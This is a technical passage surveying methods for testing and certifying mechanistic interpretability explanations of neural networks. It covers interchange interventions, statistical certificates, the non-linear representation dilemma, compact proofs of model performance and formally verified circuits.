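In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used these methods to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations. The model might therefore move six steps around that circle. It might instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and then convert 14 to February.

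Distributed alignment search showed that the neurons of layer 18 combine the starting month with the number of months to add. Just before those neurons, swaps of either input succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Just after them, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 points lower, while swaps of the answer succeeded almost every time. The same happened for questions about weekdays and hours. Both hypotheses are compatible with layer 18 combining the inputs.

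Swapping internal states between tasks can test whether a model answers months questions by moving around a circle of twelve or by ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues took the state from a months question and put it into an ordinary addition problem. The state distinguished sums such as 3 and 15, which both correspond to March and would share a position on a circle of twelve. The model output the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting 114 as a success for 14, and it never output a month. In the opposite direction, if the model uses ordinary addition, putting the state from "6+8=" into a months question should make it answer "February". Such swaps succeeded at least 40 percent of the time for all three types of question. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap.

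The researchers then traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86 percent.

This is good evidence that the model uses ordinary addition, because the circular hypothesis doesn't predict the results of the swaps between tasks. But success rates of 40 to 60 percent leave many cases unexplained. The study covers one model and only questions that require adding, and it doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February. A certificate based on it should cover only the addition step.

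### From a score to a certificate

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) turns interchange accuracies and similar test scores into statistical bounds. The evaluator first declares a distribution over inputs, a distribution over interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. For interchange accuracy, the score is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. The certificate bounds the average score over the two distributions.

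If the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance, the Hoeffding formula from the section on learned world models applies. Estimating accuracy to within 0.02 with 95 percent confidence takes about 4,600 independent tests. An evaluator who scores 30 candidate locations on the same tests and reports the best needs about 8,900 tests for the same guarantee.

An evaluator who checks the results as they come in needs a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of intervals, one after each test, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among all possible stopping points, which raises the number of tests needed to about 31,000 for a margin of 0.02.

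A version that needs fewer tests works like a series of bets. To rule out an error rate of 10 percent or more, the evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets part of it on each swap succeeding, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were 10 percent. If the rate were that high, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 would be at most 5 percent, however often the evaluator looked, so the evaluator can stop on reaching 20. With the largest stake that Asiaee allows, each success multiplies the money by 1.05 and each failure by 0.55, so 62 successes in a row are enough. In Asiaee's experiments, the stakes started at zero, so an explanation with no errors took slightly longer, 64 tests. The simple confidence sequence needed 889.

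An evaluator may also want to run more tests on swaps that are likely to fail. An unweighted average would then overstate the error rate, so each result needs a weight. Suppose 10 percent of swaps in the declared distribution involve questions that run past December, half of these swaps fail, and all others succeed. The true error rate is 5 percent. If the evaluator draws half of the tests from the declared distribution and half only from these difficult questions, 55 percent of the tests are difficult and 27.5 percent of all tests fail. Each result's weight is the swap's declared probability divided by its probability in the tests, which is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, for a difficult swap and 0.9/0.45 = 2 for any other. The weighted average error is again 5 percent. Because half of the tests always come from the declared distribution, no weight can exceed 2, which keeps a single rare result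 from dominating the average.

Asiaee compared the two ways of sampling on digit-recognition networks, with five runs of each. The table gives the median number of tests:

| Task | Ordinary sampling | Sampling aimed at past failures |
|---|---|---|
| Show that an explanation with a score near 55% is below 70% | 88 | 118 |
| Show that an explanation with a score near 92% is at least 90% | 1,217 | 3,800 |

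Aimed sampling was slower in both cases, though only slightly in the first. Failures were common enough there for ordinary sampling to find them quickly, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures. An evaluator can use aimed sampling to collect failures to study and ordinary sampling to certify a high score.

### The answer depends on the interventions

The digit-recognition experiments also show how much the score depends on the declared interventions. Each explanation was a reduced version of a network with a layer of 512 neurons. The methods removed the neurons that vary least, removed neurons at random, or replaced each removed neuron with a weighted sum of the others ("merging"). The test swapped each remaining neuron with probability 0.1 or 0.5.

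| Method | Neurons kept | Score with 10% swapped | Tests to certify 90% | Score with 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least variation | 256 | 99.0% | 64 | 68.9% |
| Merging | 256 | 98.4% | 93 | 55.9% |
| Random | 256 | 95.4% | 249 | 52.1% |
| Merging | 128 | 95.6% | 131 | 48.3% |
| Least variation | 128 | 91.7% | 4,725 | 49.3% |
| Least variation | 64 | 63.3% | not certified | 36.4% |

The number of tests is for the betting method with 10 percent of the neurons swapped. With half of them swapped, no reduced network came close to 90 percent faithfulness. The first network in the table is therefore at least 90 percent faithful under the declared distribution with 10 percent swapped, but not under the one with half swapped.

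Neither distribution is correct for every purpose. Swapping half of the neurons combines activations from two images into a state that no real image might ever produce. Swapping a tenth keeps the network closer to states that occur in use. Someone who wants to predict the effect of editing the network should test swaps that resemble the planned edits. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, from weak interventions to strong ones.

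The score also depends on how the test compares outputs. With half of the neurons swapped, one reduced network scored 67.4 percent when the test compared only the predicted digit, and 57.8 percent when it compared the predicted probabilities. With a fifth or less of the neurons swapped, the choice of comparison made no detectable difference.

Confidence intervals can't explain some of the results in these experiments. A fourth method, which sets the removed neurons to zero, scored about 10 percent, which is chance for ten digits, even when it kept 384 of the 512 neurons. Removing the same number at random scored 98.8 percent. This suggests a fault in the method or its code, and more tests would only measure the faulty score more precisely. Asiaee's earlier paper gives 77.6 percent for removing the neurons that vary least, with the same number kept and half swapped. That is well outside the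 margin of 4.6 points around the table's 68.9 percent, so the two versions probably differ in some detail, such as what replaces the removed neurons. A certificate should therefore identify the exact reduced network, not just the method that produced it.

Asiaee also applied the bounds to GPT-2 Small, but with a different score. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, that seem to be responsible. The test runs the model on an altered sentence, restores the chosen heads to their values from the original one, and measures how much of the original preference for "Mary" returns:

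recovery = (restored − altered)/(original − altered)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. Restoring 13 of the model's 144 heads recovered 97.2 percent on average, and 102 tests were enough to certify at least 90 percent. Restoring only three heads recovered 96.4 percent, and certifying the same level took 110 tests.

These scores certify that a few heads can restore the behaviour, but not what each head computes, because the test doesn't compare the heads with the variables of an algorithm. The average score can also be high when the heads restore none of the behaviour on a few sentences. If the specification requires the heads to work on every sentence, the evaluator should score each sentence as a pass or a fail and certify the failure rate.

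## When a wrong explanation passes the intervention test

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of a layer's activations under which swaps give the outputs an algorithm predicts. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function, and a network might well store a quantity in a way that no rotation can isolate. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that allowing every reversible function makes the test almost worthless. Given a network that solves a task and almost any algorithm that solves the same task, some reversible function makes every swap give the output the algorithm predicts.

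### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five conditions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
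5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third condition can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to produce every word, but this seems to be rare in practice.

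### How the map does the computing

Consider again a network that adds three digits, and suppose a researcher wants to show that it adds *x* and *y* first. The researcher applies the map to the activations for the base and source inputs, which gives each a new set of coordinates. They replace one of the base's coordinates with the source's, then run the map backwards to get activations from which the network can continue. For a layer with two coordinates, the proof builds the map like this:

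1. Give each input a serial number and write it into both coordinates. The base (1, 3, 5) becomes (135, 135), and the source (4, 5, 6) becomes (456, 456).
2. Assign the first coordinate to the variable *x* + *y*. This is legitimate because anyone who sees 456 there can work out that *x* + *y* is 9.
3. Swap the first coordinate, which gives (456, 135). No ordinary run produces this pair, so the builder of the map is still free to decide which activations it stands for.
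4. Work out the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 5 = 14. Choose activations that make the network output 14 and that nothing else has used, and let (456, 135) stand for those.

The third condition guarantees that suitable activations exist. Small changes to them leave the output the same, so the builder never runs out of them. Repeating the last step for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs gives a perfect score. In deeper networks, the proof builds the map one layer at a time.

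A researcher who believed the network adds *y* and *z* first could use the same serial numbers and let (456, 135) stand for activations that output 12. That explanation would also score 100 percent. In both cases the map is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only converts activations into an output.

The trick can even work on a network that can't do the task. After a swap between different inputs, the map determines the activations, and it can produce ones that give the right answer. Without a swap, running the map forwards and then backwards changes nothing, so the network gives its usual answer, even if that answer is wrong. This is why the theorem needs the fifth condition.

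### What happened in practice

Sutter and colleagues tested whether a computer can learn such maps. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which are much more flexible, and scored both on swaps not used in training.

One task presents four short lists of numbers. The answer is "yes" if both pairs of lists match or neither does, so guessing is right about half the time. In a trained network, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stores its intermediate results. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Flexible maps also scored over 80 percent on untrained networks with random weights.

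Another task provides a stronger test because the researchers knew which explanation was correct. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the intermediate results of the first formula and another to use those of the second. With rotations, each network's correct formula scored about 100 percent, while the wrong one scored about 75 percent in the first network and 65 percent in the second. With flexible maps, the wrong formula did about as well as the correct one.

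They then tested Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the correct next word was "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learn this task, yet flexible maps reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task.

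The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it. For the task with four lists, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores the whole first list and does everything else in one step. No map scored much above 50 percent. The flexible map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99 percent accuracy, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never passed 55 percent, even on those training swaps. It was probably too small to hold such a large table.

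Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised answers, but it may miss one that has learned to do the task itself. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the researchers also used new names, they could no longer find a map that worked on the untrained model, while the trained one still scored 100 percent with a flexible map and fairly high with a rotation. However, the score of over 80 percent on untrained networks was measured on fresh random numbers, so there the map must have learned something general about comparing lists.

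### Does a rock run every program?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem decades ago. Any physical object passes through a series of states, they pointed out, so if people may pair those states with the steps of a program however they like, even a rock runs every program. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the object must also have parts that correspond to the program's parts and affect one another in the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, observe that the new theorem is a stronger version of the old argument because it still holds under causal requirements of this kind.

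They accept the theorem and are inclined to say that the network implements the algorithm. Anyone who has the map can change one of the algorithm's variables, leave the others alone, and get the output the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation explains something. People usually want to know how a network will behave on inputs nobody has tried, on tasks with vague boundaries, or after more training, and a lookup table for one fixed set of inputs doesn't help with any of these.

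Geiger and colleagues give a small example of the difference. A circuit does the same task as before on two pairs of yes-or-no inputs instead of lists. One gate checks whether the first two inputs match, and another computes the final answer directly from all four. No gate checks whether the last two match, but a map can recover this, because they match exactly when the two gates agree. Under that map, the circuit counts as comparing each pair and then comparing the results, although the comparison of the last two inputs happens only in the map.

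Geiger and colleagues propose testing whether the explanation predicts new behaviour. For example, if a child tells whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation by comparing each pair, the skill should carry over to arrows that point up or down. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. This is a good reason to prefer some maps to others, but it doesn't establish how many variants are enough. They also suggest that contrived maps are too hard to learn in practice, which is true of the algorithm that stores the first list but not of the others.

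### The case for rotations, and its cost

Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps such as rotations. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable numbers, which leaves little room for a table. There is also reason to expect a network to store information linearly, because the next layer usually starts by taking weighted sums and can easily use anything that a weighted sum can recover.

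Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear way, but some small networks do. Recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols encoded each symbol in the direction of the activations and its position in their size. A search limited to rotations could miss such a variable, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the network lacks it.

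The title of the paper by Sutter and colleagues refers to this dilemma. Allowing only rotations can miss structure that the model has, but allowing more flexible maps can produce matches to structure it lacks, and nobody has a principled rule for choosing a level of flexibility in between. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

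### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, showed that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

A very simple adder shows how this happens. It copies each digit into its own neuron, and an output neuron adds all three at once. Take the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6) again:

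| Explanation | Neurons to swap | Prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add *x* and *y* first | First and second | 9 + 5 = 14 | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 |
| Add *y* and *z* first | Second and third | 11 + 1 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 |
| Add *x* and *z* first | First and third | 10 + 3 = 13 | 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 |

All three explanations pass the intervention test for every pair of inputs, even without a rotation. But the network doesn't add any two digits first. A researcher who tried only one would report a perfect score and have no reason to suspect that the other two would do equally well.

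An explanation can also fail at values that swaps between real inputs never produce. Suppose a network adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. It stores *x* + *y* in one neuron, and its output can't go above 27, the largest possible sum. If an engineer sets the stored sum to 30 when *z* is 5, the network will output 27, but the explanation predicts 35.

Lorenz and Tull define a stricter relation that compares the two models piece by piece. Each equation *c* in the high-level model must have a matching assembly of low-level parts, π(*c*), and for every low-level input *x* to those parts:

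φ(π(*c*)(*x*)) = *c*(φ(*x*))

This is the usual rule of abstraction, applied to each component as well as to the results of interventions. It would reject the account that gives each pair its own comparison, because no part of the circuit compares just the last two inputs. But it accepts all three explanations of the simple adder, since copying two digits and then adding them gives the same number as adding them directly. The equation also barely restricts φ, so an evaluator would still need to limit the map. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy the stricter relation.

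### Checking the tests on systems with known answers

Researchers can also check whether a test rejects explanations they know to be wrong. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with agreed high-level descriptions. The systems include a gas of moving particles, a predator–prey population, a 1970s processor simulated down to its transistors, and a transformer compiled from a known sorting program. For each system, they wrote the correct description and map by hand, then made broken versions. Of the more than thirty metrics they applied, only those based on interventions reliably separated the correct descriptions from the broken ones.

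Six further experiments each introduced one subtle fault, and interchange-intervention accuracy detected two of them. It compares only outputs and doesn't check the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the adder has an extra neuron that is always 0 in ordinary runs but adds to the output if it changes. Swapping the neuron's value between runs on real inputs replaces 0 with 0, so it never reveals the neuron's influence.

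Méloux and colleagues propose a different metric, the Causal Abstraction Error. One version works as follows:

1. Choose one or more high-level variables at random and give them random values.
2. Pick a random low-level state that matches those values.
3. Sometimes also disturb the low-level variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
4. Run both models and measure how far apart they are on the high-level variables being scored.
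5. Average the result over many such trials.

This metric detected all six faults. Without the third step, it missed two of them, including one in which a hidden variable influenced the system. But in one experiment, the disturbances used in the third step pushed the system into states it never normally reaches, which made the correct explanation look worse and the faulty one harder to tell apart from it.

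About 30 trials were enough to detect the fault in most systems, but the number needed depends on how often the fault appears. In the sorting experiment, the wrong explanation failed only when the first item was the smallest, which happens once in 15 trials on average for a list of 15. Detecting the fault with 95 percent probability took about 2.5 trials per list item, or 38 for that list.

The benchmark gives good evidence against relying on interchange accuracy alone, but weaker evidence that the new metric would work on a trained language model. Its only transformer was compiled rather than trained. The explanation left variables out in only two of the main systems, so the evidence for disturbing such variables comes mostly from the small planted faults. The metric also takes the map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still make a map complicated enough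 to pass.

### What an evaluator should require

The researcher should name the permitted kind of map before searching for one, and state how many adjustable parameters it has. They should also report scores for whole neurons and for rotations, even if they prefer a more flexible map. If only the flexible map succeeds, the evaluator should attribute the score to the map until other evidence shows that the network itself performs the computation.

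The researcher can get some of that evidence by repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network, with the same data, the same kind of map and the same amount of training for the map. A score of 95 percent on the original network is weak evidence if the untrained copy reaches 90. The evaluator should also ask for the original network's accuracy without any swaps, since a network that gets the task wrong can't be running an algorithm that gets it right.

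Test inputs should be new in every respect that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. For the sentences about Juana and Kristi, that means new names and new objects as well as new sentences. If anyone plans to edit the network, the tests should also set its variables to values that no ordinary input produces, and disturb the neurons that the explanation leaves out.

Finally, the researcher should search just as hard for a match with at least one rival algorithm that gives the same answers by different steps. If the rival also passes, the researcher can certify only what the two explanations have in common. For the simple adder, all three explanations agree that the output is the sum of the digits, but the researcher could not certify which digits the network adds first.

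## Proving that an explanation matches the network

Intervention tests can come with a statistical bound on the average error, but the explanation may still fail badly on a rare input. Only a proof can rule this out for every input in a stated region.

Suppose an engineer finds that a chatbot reveals a password whenever a certain group of neurons is active, and switches those neurons off. The engineer needs to know whether the chatbot can still reveal the password in some other way, and whether the change has spoiled any answers that were fine before. Both questions are about all inputs, so even after a thousand successful tests, the engineer would need a proof to settle them.

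Programmers fix most software bugs without proving anything, so this argument is strongest where one failure would do serious damage or where somebody is trying to cause one. Proofs also take a lot of work, and they need a precise specification and a region of inputs small enough for a verifier to handle. Nobody can prove that a large language model never writes anything harmful, because "harmful" has no precise definition and the model accepts any text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes a clear gap between explanations and safety guarantees. Most methods for finding which parts of a model produce a behaviour explain the choice of a single word or word fragment, while many behaviours develop over a long answer.

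### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

If a network has few possible inputs, running it on all of them proves how accurate it is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding the network makes a shorter proof possible. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

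Each network has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so 50 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of 40. The head then copies what it attends to, which is nearly always the largest number.

Gross and colleagues turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies. One of them relies on the head taking an average. Whether the right answer beats a particular wrong one depends on the sign of a sum, with one term for each number in the sequence. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the sum for 50, 10, 20, 5 is

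*s*(50) + *s*(10) + *s*(20) + *s*(5)

This is exactly halfway between the sums for 50, 10, 10, 5 and for 50, 20, 20, 5. (The terms also depend on the last number, but that is 5 in all three sequences.) If the network is right on those two sequences, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and there are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of these. It assumes the numbers come in the least favourable order.

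A shorter proof also uses the steep rise in weight. Numbers far below the largest barely affect the result, so the proof can assume the worst case for all of them together instead of checking each one.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
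| Also treat small numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the trick described below | 34.9% | 2 million |

The trick tightens bounds that are loose because the proof assumes the worst about several quantities separately. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of *f* + *g*. In one case *f* is 5 and *g* is −4, and in the other *f* is 1 and *g* is 0. The sum is 1 in both cases, but adding the two separate minimums gives −3. If the proof first moves the part of *g* that depends on the case into *f*, the separate minimums add up to 1, which is correct. Understanding the network reveals which quantities vary together and which hardly vary at all.

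The guarantees still fall as the proofs get shorter because the networks follow the description only approximately. A proof has to hold even if the unexplained parts of a network take the most harmful values possible, whereas a tester might set them to average or random values. The guarantee therefore also measures how good the explanation is. For proofs of the same length, networks that matched the description more closely tended to get higher guarantees.

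### Why small errors add up

The head computes its weights by multiplying several matrices. The strongest pattern in the product is about 600 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that pattern loses very little. But a short proof needs to avoid multiplying out the matrices. Simplifying each matrix separately instead leaves several small errors, without showing how they combine. Gross and colleagues found that assuming the worst combination gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee of accuracy worthless.

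A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but they could add up to 1. To use the smaller figure, a proof must show why the errors can't all have the same sign, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short way to show this. They suggest that researchers could settle for estimates that treat unexplained errors as typical. Such estimates might be useful, but they would no longer cover every input.

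Another response is to explain more of the network, so that less is left over. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers, *a* and *b*, and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier explanations described what went into and came out of a layer of 512 neurons, but not how the layer worked, so checking them meant running all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons act like thin rectangles under a curve, whose total area approximates an integral. For a possible answer *c* and a frequency *k*, the integral from −π to π is

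∫ ReLU(cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies the rectangle at one value of φ, and a standard argument bounds the total error from the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. Computing this bound takes time proportional to the number of parameters and doesn't require running the network on every pair. At the frequency the paper illustrates, neighbouring neurons are about 0.054 apart on average. If they were evenly spaced, the bound would be about a fifth of the integral's typical size.

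Compact proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues turned explanations into programs that must return a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only produce a weak bound. They couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier explanation. The program based on their own explanation, which combines elements of both, guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks and ran three times as fast as trying every input.

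This addresses part of the problem with flexible maps. A map that contains a lookup table of answers can pass an intervention test, but it would hardly shorten a proof, because checking the table takes about as long as running every input. The evidence is still indirect, because the theorem is about the network's accuracy, and failing to find a short proof doesn't show that none exists. For the other 55 percent of networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof may be too loose.

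All these explanations took people a lot of work for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a trained network that describes the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. Write ε for the bound on the description's error after a given layer. If the next layer can stretch differences by at most a factor *K*, and the description of that layer's own step is off by at most *t*, then

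new ε = *K* × old ε + *t*

With *K* = 2 and *t* = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and about 102 after ten.

Part of *t* comes from features that act on the same neuron. Applying ReLU to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results, so the proof can't just add up the effects of the features. In the paper, penalising this overlap during training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent in a language model with 33 million parameters, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reproduced the activations. With a stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder. The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons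 but still worthless for the whole model, so the obstacle that Gross and colleagues identified remains.

### Circuits that agree with the network over a region

A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers usually test one by setting everything outside it to fixed values, such as zero or an average, and comparing the outputs on sample inputs. Replacing values in this way is called patching. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that the outputs agree to within a tolerance δ, and they define two guarantees:

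- Input robustness: the outputs agree for every input in a region, such as all small changes to a set of images, with the rest of the network at fixed values.
- Patching robustness: the outputs agree on chosen reference inputs whatever values the rest of the network takes, provided that some input in the region produces those values.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. For patching robustness, the full network receives a second input, and its activations fill in the values outside the circuit. The verifier then bounds how far the circuit's output can be from the output it should match.

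The whole network passes both tests as a circuit of itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. The basic algorithm is greedy:

1. Start with the whole network.
2. Pick a component and ask the verifier whether the circuit still passes without it.
3. If the verifier proves that it does, remove the component. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Continue until every component has had a turn.

Removing one component at a time can leave unnecessary ones behind. In the paper's example, a network combines six components with "exclusive or", which makes two equal values cancel out, and its output always equals the input *x*₂. One possible circuit has three components, with the values *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁. Removing either copy of *x*₁ makes the output wrong, but removing both leaves *x*₂, which is right. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four grades of minimality:

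| Grade | Meaning | Verifier calls for *n* components |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | About log *n* |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Up to about *n*² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | About *n*, under the condition below |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit passes | Possibly exponentially many |

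The greedy algorithm finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components is safe in this way when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region could also come from a single input in it. The last condition is hard to meet because activations in different layers of a real network don't vary independently.

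To find the smallest circuit, they search for groups of components where every passing circuit must include at least one member of each group. If every passing circuit needs A, and also needs B or C, then the smallest has at least two components. In their experiments, they searched only for groups of up to three components. The groups they found gave a lower limit on the size of any passing circuit. Some of the greedy circuits were exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit passes.

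The table gives the input robustness results for 100 proved circuits per task and 100 that the same greedy algorithm found by checking sample inputs. The circuit components are neurons for the digits task and image filters for the other tasks.

| Task | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
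| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held over the region and needed only a few more components. Finding a circuit by sampling took less than a second. The results for patching were similar. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits that used zeros or averages held over the region.

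This is strong evidence that agreement on a few sample inputs is a poor guide to agreement on nearby ones. But the proofs cover only small regions around chosen images, and the networks are small enough for an existing verifier to handle. The guarantee also covers only the outputs. It narrows down which components matter but doesn't show what each one computes.

### Circuits that stay the same when the data change

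To find a circuit for "crocodile", an algorithm needs photographs of crocodiles, and replacing a few of them can change the circuit it finds. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this, which requires no verifier:

1. Delete each photograph with probability 0.6.
2. Run any circuit-finding algorithm on the remaining photographs.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the algorithm selects each component.
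4. Keep the components that, with 99.9 percent confidence, it would select more than 95 percent of the time.

Suppose somebody then replaces one photograph. In 60 percent of the runs, step 1 deletes that photograph anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. It can affect at most 40 percent of the runs, and a component that had more than 95 percent of the votes keeps more than 55 percent. In general, if *p* is the probability of deletion and τ is the required share of the votes, a component keeps its majority after *r* additions, deletions or replacements as long as

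τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) ≥ ½

With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this holds for one change but not for two. Higher deletion rates allow more changes, up to 59 in one of the paper's experiments, but they leave the algorithm with less data in each run.

The certificate guarantees only that the majority vote on each certified component stays the same. The formula doesn't support the stronger claim by Anani and colleagues that the decision about each certified component stays the same. Suppose the algorithm selects a component unless one misleading photograph is present. The component gets every vote without that photograph and 60 percent with it. That is still a majority, but it is below the required 95 percent, so adding the photograph removes the component from the certified circuit.

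On standard photographs, the certified circuits kept 34 percent of an image classifier's components and recognised their own class 95 percent of the time, while ordinary circuits kept 70 percent and recognised theirs 83 percent of the time. These accuracy figures are weak evidence that the circuits match the network. An explanation of the network should reproduce its mistakes, but on a set of unusually difficult photographs the certified circuits scored 94 percent and the full network only 7 percent. The test also shows each circuit only photographs of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 percent.

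Stability and faithfulness are different properties. An algorithm that always returned the same ten neurons would be perfectly stable, whatever those neurons did. The circuits that Hadad and colleagues prove faithful might change completely with a different set of images. Proving both properties therefore requires both certificates, but only the stability method currently works on large networks. That method takes about 2.4 times as long as running the underlying algorithm once. Anani and colleagues also applied it to GPT-2 Small, where the certified circuits had 38 to 75 percent fewer connections with no loss of accuracy on three tasks.

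### Replacement networks and paraphrases

Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers base many explanations on a replacement network. This network has many units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. One type of replacement network, the sparse autoencoder, reproduces the activations at one point in the model. Another type, the transcoder, reproduces what one block of neurons adds to those activations.

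Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined replacement networks for five families of openly available models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. They first tested whether the active features stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, while for a major one a language model rewords the whole sentence. For each sentence and layer, they recorded the paraphrases' activations and drew a box covering the range of each activation. They then searched the box for the point that most changed the 20 strongest features.

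Their overlap score divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Two lists of 20 with 10 features in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers:

| Model | Replacement network | Minor paraphrases | Major paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
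| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
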